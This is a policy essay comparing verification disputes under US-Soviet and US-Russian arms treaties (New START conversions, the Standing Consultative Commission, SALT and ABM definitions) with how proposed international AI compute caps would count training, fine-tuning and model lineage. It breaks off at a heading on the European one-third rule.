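The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* lists several examples. The United States had emptied 50 silos of Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 and another 50 of Minuteman III missiles by 2008, but all 100 still counted as if they held missiles because it had not blown them up or dug them out. American B-1 bombers continued to count after they stopped carrying nuclear weapons. The US Navy had converted four submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place, so each still counted as carrying 24 ballistic missiles with eight warheads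 apiece, although it carried none. Together the submarines added 4 × 24 × 8 = 768 warheads to the American total, nearly 13 percent of the 6,000 that START I allowed.

START I made it hard to cheat by converting weapons. To remove a submarine's launch tubes from the count, a country had to cut out the missile section. To eliminate a bomber, it had to cut off the tail and wings and cut the fuselage in two. Observers therefore didn't need to judge whether engineers could restore the weapon.

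New START's negotiators made the rules less burdensome. An owner could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by making it incapable of using the relevant weapons, if the other side could confirm the result. *New START ABA*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' copy of the US government's article-by-article analysis, says this gave both sides considerable flexibility. The owner could use a listed procedure or develop its own. It had to exhibit the first converted item of each type and open later ones to inspection.

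### Russia's objection to American conversions

The United States used the new rules on its Trident submarines and B-52H bombers. On each of its 14 submarines, it disabled four of the 24 launch tubes, apparently by removing the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolting the covers shut. This took 56 tubes out of the count. It also converted 41 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It seems to have done this largely by removing the connection between a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism and the aircraft's equipment.

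In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, the United States declared 652 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 in total, exactly the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia replied that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of using nuclear weapons. That October, its foreign ministry told TASS (2018) that the United States was over the limit by 101. Russia was also counting the 56 tubes, the 41 bombers and four silos that the United States had classified as training silos, which brought its count of the American total to 901.

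Russia complained mainly that American crews could reverse the conversions. The United States answered that the treaty did not require permanent changes, and that Russia could check through inspections that the tubes remained disabled. The two governments mostly agreed about what American engineers had done to the tubes, but disagreed about whether "incapable" meant unable to launch a missile as they were or unable to do so even after repairs.

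The American reading has better support. The negotiators had deliberately dropped START I's requirement of destruction. Under the listed procedures for submarine tubes, an owner could either make the tube too short or too narrow for the smallest missile or remove components needed for a launch, so the treaty allowed changes that a shipyard could undo. SALT II's test for aircraft had not mentioned permanence either.

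Russia had a stronger argument about confirmation. The treaty required that the other side be able to confirm the results, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the other side could not reject the owner's procedure. By the US government's own analysis, the owner could keep using a new procedure while the other side asked questions about it. A right to confirm is weaker if a failure to confirm has no consequences. This mattered more for the bombers than for the tubes, because inspectors can see a bolted cover more easily than they can check that wiring is missing throughout an aircraft.

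New START counted "full-scale" silo launchers used for training. The United States said its four training silos were replicas that could not launch missiles, so they were not full-scale launchers. Russia replied that the treaty had no category called "training silos". The American argument is reasonable if "full-scale" refers to function, but less so if it refers to size. The argument was also awkward because the United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START I.

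The governments reportedly considered a joint statement saying they disagreed about the conversions, but did not issue one. FAS later reported that talks were continuing in the treaty's consultative commission.

New START expired in February 2026, ending the right to inspections on which the American answer relied. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* says 30 converted B-52s in the active fleet could regain their nuclear role fairly quickly. (Russia's figure of 41 probably also counts aircraft in storage.) A December 2024 law allows the Air Force to convert them back but does not require it, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Representative Adam Smith, a senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, objected that converting them back would cost a great deal of money. But the Air Force estimated that restoring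 some of the bombers would cost only $4.5 million, as Albon reported in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024).

The low estimate supports Russia's claim that the bomber conversions were easy to reverse, though it does not show that they broke the treaty. The evidence on the submarines is less clear. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines within days of New START's expiry. Those missiles may have gone into reopened tubes, but the Navy also had ordinary tubes to fill. Earlier official US data listed 280 tubes that still counted under the treaty, 71 of which had no missile deployed in them.

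## Who decides when the parties disagree

The United States and Russia were still arguing over the converted submarines and bombers when New START expired, partly because nobody had the authority to settle the matter. American and Soviet negotiators had set up joint commissions where the two governments could explain themselves and, if both agreed, write a clarification, but they never gave a court or a panel of neutral experts the power to rule on whether a weapon belonged to a treaty category. The first commission was the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which served the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreements.

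### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments created the SCC in December 1972. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. They were to "consider" questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase was useful because it let one government ask about something odd without accusing the other of cheating. Each side decided for itself what information to give in reply.

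The commission could not rule on anything, because it had one delegation from each country and neither side could outvote the other. The president, not the American commissioner, decided which questions the United States would raise, after an interagency group had studied the intelligence.

The proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, defended this rule at a closed hearing, later released as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were "coming unglued". Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the rule also left officials able to tell the public only that they had resolved every question, when people were more inclined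 to believe a specific charge than a general denial.

The commission spent most of its time on practical matters, such as procedures for dismantling old launchers, and only a small fraction on disputes. The Soviet delegation insisted on raising about as many complaints as it received. Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones, and thought only one of the Soviet complaints was legitimate. Both witnesses had run the American side of the commission, so they had some reason to think well of it.

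### A question it closed and one it passed on

In 1973 American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. The SALT I Interim Agreement banned work on additional ICBM silos begun after 1 July 1972, so the new silos would have violated it if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said they were hardened launch-control posts. The two delegations discussed the silos during 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence kept watching them, and in early 1977 Washington accepted the explanation and closed the matter.

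The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study, put the number of these silos at about 150 and noted that they had blow-away doors and launcher-type suspension equipment. The study still found it implausible that Moscow would have risked an illegal programme too large to go undetected.

Some disputes ended without either side admitting a violation. The United States complained that a Soviet air defence radar, the SA-5, might have tracked ballistic missiles in tests, which the ABM Treaty restricted. The Soviet Union denied any violation, and the activity stopped shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept out the weather, but it nearly halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them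 in 1979.

The commission could not settle the dispute over the SS-19, a Soviet ICBM. The Interim Agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States had wanted a limit on volume, but according to Graybeal, Soviet officials refused because they "knew full well" how big the SS-19 would be. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile.

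That benchmark was the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres. The SS-19's volume was about 100 cubic metres, 45 percent larger. But the two sides had agreed to limit only the growth of silos, to no more than 10 to 15 percent in their dimensions. The Heritage Foundation calculated that a 15 percent increase in both depth and diameter would add almost 52 percent to a silo's volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, maintained that the agreement did not allow the full increase in both dimensions.

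The United States raised the SS-19 in the commission in early 1975. The delegations soon dropped the issue because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a definition of a heavy missile. Graybeal thought bargaining over it in two places meant the United States was "likely to buy the same horse twice". SALT II eventually defined a heavy missile as one heavier than the heaviest existing light missile, which was the SS-19.

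More information helped with the silos because the disagreement was about what they were for. It would not have helped with the SS-19, because both sides knew the missile was bigger and Moscow had never accepted the American definition. Graybeal told the senators that a one-sided statement does not bind the other government and that "silence does not mean agreement". Some of the later anger arose because members of Congress had come away from official American briefings believing that the statement would control the size of Soviet missiles. One complained to Graybeal that the SS-19 violated the agreement "as presented to Congress".

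### Public findings

The Reagan administration changed the practice by publishing its findings on disputes that were still open. Congress had asked for a report on Soviet compliance. In the first one, dated 23 January 1984 and now at the Reagan Library, the administration graded its findings by how certain it was. In addition to the "probable" violation over the SS-25, it found that Soviet encryption of telemetry was a violation and that a radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" was. It also found a "likely" violation of the limit on underground nuclear tests. It described its evidence on the tests as ambiguous and its evidence on the SS-25 as "somewhat ambiguous".

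Under the SCC's mandate, ambiguity was a reason for the two sides to talk, but the new reports made public charges and attached ambiguity as a qualification. The State Department had already released an account of SALT I compliance in February 1978, which drew Soviet objections, but that account dealt largely with questions the two sides had closed or passed to the SALT II negotiators.

Moscow answered the 1984 report with a memorandum alleging American violations, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1984)). The Reagan administration reported again in February 1985 and found the Soviet explanations still inadequate. It issued another report in December, and Tass dismissed nine allegations as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*. The reports became annual, and President Bush sent one in 1991, the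 Soviet Union's last year (Bush (1991), *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*).

Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the first Reagan administration played down the SCC and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. Buchheim had told the senators in 1979 that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to it in public. However, the administration told Congress that it had discussed all seven issues in the 1984 report with Moscow, in the SCC and through other diplomatic channels. The questions had also become harder because Soviet encryption hid some of the data that might have answered them. It is therefore hard to say how much of the deadlock was due to publicity.

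### The decision to drop the SALT II limits

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits (Reagan Library, 1986). To the complaints about the SS-25 and encryption, he added the Krasnoyarsk radar, the growth of Soviet forces and slow progress in the Geneva arms talks. He also argued that SALT II was flawed, that the Senate had never approved it, and that it would have expired at the end of 1985 even with Senate approval.

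With so many reasons listed, it is hard to tell how much the compliance disputes mattered. In a later directive (White House), Reagan called Soviet noncompliance the "primary reason". The secret order behind the announcement, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, gives nearly the same reasons as the public statement, which is some evidence that the charges were not made only for public effect. But Reagan thought the treaty codified a Soviet arms build-up, so he had little reason to accept a doubtful explanation to save it. In the secret order, he also directed the Pentagon to preserve options for withholding American data, including by encrypting telemetry, one of the practices he was accusing Moscow of.

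The United States stayed within the limits for six more months, partly because it was retiring two old submarines anyway. It exceeded them on 28 November, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles without dismantling anything to compensate.

In July, at Moscow's request, the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) held a special session on a decision Reagan had already made in May. Djerejian (1986), in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian*, said the Americans would answer questions about the decision and also expected to discuss Soviet compliance. The Americans invited the Soviet side to join in a policy of mutual restraint, and it declined.

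### Exploitation or unclear text

Reagan and the Heritage Foundation saw the disputes as part of a deliberate pattern. In its 1978 study, Heritage argued that Soviet negotiators left terms in SALT I undefined wherever a definition would have covered a weapon they were about to test. The SS-19 fits this account well, and Graybeal, who defended the commission, described the Soviet motive in much the same way. Heritage's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* concluded that Moscow would have no incentive to comply if the United States observed the treaty unconditionally. Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy has since made similar arguments about Russian circumvention of later treaties.

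The Federation of American Scientists disagreed in its March 1984 Public Interest Report. It thought most of the charges concerned issues "at the fringes of the stated treaty provisions" and that few, if any, could be proven. It conceded that the Soviets were "obviously trying to exploit" loopholes, but compared this to hard bargaining in American business. It also thought the stakes were small. The SS-25 might give Moscow a few years' head start on a second new missile, but the collapse of SALT II would free Soviet production lines that could build missiles faster than American ones. The Federation recommended tough private negotiation.

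Despite their tone, both camps believed that Soviet designers built weapons up to the limits of the treaty text and sometimes went slightly past them. They disagreed about whether a treaty with a government that behaved this way was still worth having.

The radar near Krasnoyarsk was the worst case for the Federation. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's border and face outward, but a radar for tracking satellites could go anywhere. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, and Moscow said it was for tracking satellites. The Federation doubted that it was for ordinary tracking or early warning, and thought it would probably guide attacks on satellites. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, so the administration was right on that charge. His admission does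 not prove the other charges, and Graybeal had said in 1979 that he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements themselves, only of a deadline for dismantling old launchers.

### Updating a line by agreement

A new weapon can make a definition obsolete even if nobody is trying to exploit the definition. START I's negotiators provided for this in an agreed statement, which FAS reproduces. If a party thought an emerging weapon "could be a new kind of strategic offensive arm", it could raise the question in the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. A new kind of arm fits none of the existing categories, whereas a new type of ICBM, which the SS-25 was alleged to be, is still an ICBM.

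The new-kinds clause is weak because the owner did not have to stop work while the commission discussed the weapon, and the weapon stayed outside the limits unless both sides agreed to include it. START I went further on the basing of weapons abroad, requiring the parties to discuss any ambiguity and, if necessary, provide information. The new-kinds clause did at least give each side the right to ask about a weapon before it entered service, when its owner had less to lose. New START kept a similar right.

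The ABM Treaty needed a more specific update in the 1990s. It limited defences against strategic missiles but not theatre defences, which are designed to stop shorter-range missiles. It also banned giving other systems the ability to stop strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode", but it didn't define either ban with figures. Graybeal had thought this vagueness wise, because exact limits would encourage the other side to design around them. But by the 1990s the United States was developing theatre interceptors so capable that it was unclear which category they belonged to.

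After nearly four years of talks, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements on 26 September 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) reproduces the American summaries.

| | Slower theatre systems | Faster theatre systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3.0 km/s, as demonstrated | Above 3.0 km/s |
| Target speed in tests | No more than 5.0 km/s | No more than 5.0 km/s |
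| Target range in tests | No more than 3,500 km | No more than 3,500 km |
| Status if tests stay within these limits | Complies with the ABM Treaty | Owner judges whether it complies |

The speed and range limits for target missiles roughly match, since a ballistic missile needs a speed of about 5 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to fly 10,000. The negotiators based the line largely on what each side did in tests, which others could track, much as the INF Treaty did for ballistic missiles.

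The rule was clear for slower interceptors but left the dispute over faster ones mostly unresolved, because each government would judge its own systems, and the United States had already certified its fastest planned naval interceptor as compliant. Each side said it had no plans for land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5, but it could change those plans. The parties banned space-based theatre interceptors because they saw no practical way to tell them from strategic ones. They also agreed to exchange data on the covered systems every year and to give ten days' notice of interceptor tests against ballistic targets.

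The agreements never took effect. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000 and made START II depend on American approval of them. The Clinton administration never sent them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the ABM Treaty itself. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from that treaty in June 2002, and the agreements lapsed with it.

### What consultation needs

A commission with the power to rule on disputes might not have done much better, because it would still have lacked the Soviet weight data needed to classify the SS-25 and the test data needed to classify the 9M729. Consultation works better when the parties have agreed beforehand which data they must give each other, as they did in START I and the 1997 agreements.

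They also need somewhere for technical experts to review that data without each question becoming a public accusation. Graybeal said the SCC had clarified the SA-5 radar's activity without either side revealing its intelligence sources. Complete secrecy has the drawback Muskie described, so Graybeal suggested keeping a question private during discussion and then considering whether to publish the result.

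Data and a forum are not enough to settle disputes if a government no longer wants the agreement. Graybeal expected Moscow to work to keep disputes from undermining SALT for as long as it thought SALT served Soviet interests, and the same applied to Washington. The 1997 agreements had exact figures, a data exchange and a commission with 25 years' experience, but they failed because the United States withdrew from the treaty they would have updated.

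## What proposed compute caps count

No international compute cap exists, so no joint commission has ever had to classify an AI training run. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several caps, and their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. A few laws already use computation totals to decide which developers must do extra safety work and disclosure, but they don't limit the size of the models developers may train.

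### The position in late 2026

In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi put the number of signatories at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but proposed no limit.

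The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation with five elements, including a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, but called a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the speed limit to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Enforcing this wait would not require counting operations.

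Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills, none of them law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the toughest. It would let a federal testing body require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier models. Computation is an obvious input, so this power could become a compute cap for American companies. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The original July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers by size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

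There is much less internationally. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not impose any limits.

### Four drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* sets out the limits in four proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, with the United States and China in charge and a halt that could last decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a set total of compute. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

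| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips or the equivalent |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and others | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 |

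The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is worded more firmly than their paper. They mention 10^25 as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals cite, and say that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group presumably had a ban in mind.

The lowest ban is slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their line by mid-2025. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to a figure David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, gave in November. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would therefore hold leading developers at about their present scale, while a ban at 10^24 would limit them to about a thousandth of it.

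### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. This definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) and large searches over training settings, if those searches update parameters.

The draft counts work as training only if it changes a model's parameters. Writing better prompts to get better answers doesn't do that, and neither does producing synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP having an existing model write and check practice problems, then trains a new model on the best of them with 9×10^23. Only the second figure counts, so the total leaves out more than nine-tenths of the computation and stays below the ban's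 threshold. Inspectors would still see the training data and would have to approve the methods used in any run above 10^22 FLOP.

The definition covers an abandoned training run, which must stay under the limit, but the text doesn't count its computation toward the run that replaces it. A developer with enough approvals could therefore make ten attempts at 9×10^23 FLOP each and keep the best.

The lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, also creates a problem for new models. The draft defines post-training as a training run that follows a model's pre-training (the long first run on large amounts of data), and also as any training of a model older than the agreement. The commentary explains the limit only by reference to the older models, many of which took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and are free for anyone to download. If a developer pre-trains a new model with 10^23 FLOP, the articles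 forbid adding 5×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, even though the combined total would be legal as a single pre-training run. The developer's lawyers would certainly cite the commentary to argue that the limit was meant only for older models.

A compute cap also needs a rule for counting operations, because chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths and work faster with shorter ones. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the equivalent in 16-bit numbers, "whichever is higher". A run of 8×10^23 operations on 8-bit numbers would therefore count in full. The definition does not give a conversion rate, but if each 32-bit operation counted as two 16-bit ones, a run with the same number of 32-bit operations would count as 1.6×10^24 and be illegal.

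The draft treats purpose more strictly than SALT II did for bombers. Unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so no party could argue about a model's purpose as Moscow did about the Backfire bomber's mission. Purpose would still matter for exemptions, because the agreement's technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. A developer seeking an exemption would have to convince officials of the model's purpose, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.

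### Definitions already in law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer makes to an earlier model. The definition does not mention synthetic data or discarded runs.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. One of the Act's explanatory recitals counts compute used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The developer with the practice problems would therefore be over the European threshold but under the draft treaty's, which is ten times lower. From the recital's wording alone, one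 could argue that a discarded run counts, because the developer intended it to improve the model. Fine-tuning after release seems not to count.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. The bill counted the cost of the final training run but not of earlier failures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

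These definitions can be loose because a misclassified company has to write more reports, and regulators and courts can settle any dispute. Under an international cap, the same mistake could stop a project, and no court would have authority over the parties.

### One run measured three ways

Total FLOP measures the size of a run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a set of chips can calculate. The number of chips is a cruder measure of that speed, so drafters usually convert it into equivalents of one model, the Nvidia H100, which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

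A hypothetical training run uses 5,000 H100s for 30 days. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' 16-bit speed, but they are busy only half the time, so each chip averages 989 trillion operations per second. Over 2.6 million seconds, the run totals about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. The table compares it with the same total spread over fewer chips and with a short burst on many more. The speed row uses the limits listed for Miotti and others and assumes they apply to a cluster's 16-bit capacity.

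| | 5,000 chips, 30 days | 100 chips, 1,500 days | 20,000 chips, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 1.3×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | 7×10^22 |
| FLOP per second | 4.9×10^18 | 9.9×10^16 | 2×10^19 |
| Under a total limit of 10^24, monitored from 10^22 | Banned | Banned | Monitored |
| Under a total limit of 10^27, licensed from 10^25 | Licensed | Licensed | Unrestricted |
| Under a speed limit of 10^19, licensed from 10^17 | Licensed | Unrestricted | Banned |
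| Under a chip limit of 16 | Monitored site | Monitored site | Monitored site |

Of the three measures, the total is the closest to what the drafters worry about, since it is the best guide to how capable the finished model will be. But it builds up over weeks, and an outsider can't read it off a building. Speed and chip numbers are fixed before anyone starts a run, although a speed limit catches the harmless one-hour burst and misses a patient developer with 100 chips. (Few companies would wait four years for a model.)

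Scher and colleagues use the chip limit to make the cap on total compute hard to evade. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned total of 10^24. Anyone with fewer chips could stay outside the inspection system but would have no practical way to reach that total.

This moves some of the argument to what counts as one set of chips. Under the draft, chips belong together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work together on a job. An inspector can check the first two conditions, but the third depends on how the chips are used. The draft includes it because developers can split a training run across distant sites. The draft also bars parties from breaking up clusters to avoid the rule.

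### Why count computation, and for how long

Scher and colleagues accept computation as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer also has to plan and pay for computation in advance, on specialised chips that few companies make. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of a finished model can miss dangers the testers haven't thought of, and they come too late if the model is already out of control. I find this a persuasive case for having some compute limit. The missile export rules similarly use payload and range as a proxy.

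The main objection is that compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^23 FLOP in two years, and the sixteen unmonitored H100s could do it in 81 days. After four years, they would need nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

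American companies are already arguing about the opposite error. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's complaint that its 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the threshold about 100 times below the leading models. Sacks has a point if the aim is to regulate only the few most advanced developers, and in that case the threshold should rise as the leaders move ahead. But it has to fall if the aim is to keep anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger.

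Lowering the limit makes the cap harder to police. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can find most data centres with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them, whereas 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less computation than before.

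Either way, somebody needs the authority to change the threshold. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

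## Fine-tuning and distillation: when a changed model counts as a new one

Developers rarely train a model from scratch when they can build on an existing one. They may train the existing model further, or use it to generate text to train a smaller model. Either way, much of the computation behind the result happened before the latest training run began, so a compute cap needs a rule for how much of that earlier computation to count.

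### What fine-tuning adds

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is 6 × N × T, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) and T is the number of tokens it processes. Fine-tuning usually leaves N unchanged but needs far fewer tokens, so it takes much less computation than the original run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that Meta used about 3.5×10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3 405B on examples of good answers, roughly 1 percent of what it had used for pre-training. For Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, researchers at AllenAI added a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the computation in the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

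Fine-tuning can use little compute compared with the original training and still exceed a cap. Meta's fine-tuning used 3.5 times the limit of 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose for post-training. The AllenAI stage used a twentieth of the compute at which monitoring would begin under their draft, so it would not have needed approval.

Fine-tuning can still improve a model that has already had a lot of it. In September 2026 the American company Cognition released SWE-2, a coding model made by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the extra training raised the model's score on the FrontierCode test from 44.2 to 50.0 percent, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its score on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 rose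 from 21.5 to 27.3 percent, less than half of Fable's 55.8.

Reinforcement learning has made post-training a much larger share of total training computation. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and say they would not have expected this a year earlier. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* traces OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series to one base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to post-training alone. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, the coding company Cursor used more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model.

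That may not become the norm. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which pre-training still gets the largest share of an optimal budget, and the share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows. The model is simplified, so it is weak evidence about what companies will do.

Compute for reinforcement learning is also harder to count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the compute for writing the model's attempts at each problem, running a reference copy of the model over them, and updating the parameters. The first two steps take about 2 × N × T each and the third takes 6 × N × T, so a rule that counted only the updates would miss 40 percent of the compute. It would count a run of 1.5×10^23 FLOP as 9×10^22, which is below Scher and colleagues' post-training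 limit. Their definition of training covers only work that changes a model's parameters, and lawyers could argue over whether that includes writing the attempts.

The total also doesn't show how a developer used the compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, shows that the same budget can go toward a larger model, longer training, more attempts or better scoring, and recommends that researchers publish the split. Inspectors would need that breakdown to apply any rule that counts only some of these uses.

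### Last run or whole lineage

The simplest rule counts only the latest training run. Scher and colleagues' limits work this way, so a developer could exceed the post-training limit through a series of small runs. With 5,000 H100 chips at a monitored site, a developer could finish a run of 9×10^21 FLOP, too small to need approval, in about half an hour. A hundred such runs, each starting from the previous run's model, would take about two days and add 9×10^23 FLOP, nine times the post-training limit.

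Inspectors watching the chips would probably notice, and could argue that the hundred runs were really one. They would find little in the draft to support this, because it doesn't define when one run ends and the next begins. Engineers routinely stop a run, save the model and restart it later. The chip limit does more to stop people outside monitored sites, since the same chain would take sixteen H100s almost two years.

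Developers could also fine-tune ten copies of a model in parallel, using 9×10^22 FLOP on each, and then merge them by averaging their parameters. Each run would be under the limit, but the merged model would contain the results of 9×10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the compute for the shared base once and adding the compute used to fine-tune each copy. When a developer combines separate models into one larger system, however, they would count only the largest component. They concede that developers could exploit this to hide computation. That risk may be acceptable under a reporting law, but under a cap it would give developers an obvious way around the limit.

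Lineage accounting closes these gaps by adding up all the computation behind a model, including the training of any model it inherits parameters from. California's SB 53 takes this approach by counting the original run together with later fine-tuning. Under a cap, though, the rule would most restrict people who had used very little computation themselves. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 10^19 FLOP, or about three hours on one H100. OpenAI used roughly 5×10^24 FLOP to train the model. With a cap of 10^24, the hospital would be five times over the limit before it began fine-tuning.

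Scher and colleagues avoid this result because their post-training limit ignores the computation that went into an older model. A better version of their rule would add up all the computation anyone has applied to a model since the agreement began, and ignore any before that. This would let the hospital go ahead while stopping the developer with a hundred short runs. But each new owner would need a reliable record of what earlier owners had done.

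### The European one-third rule

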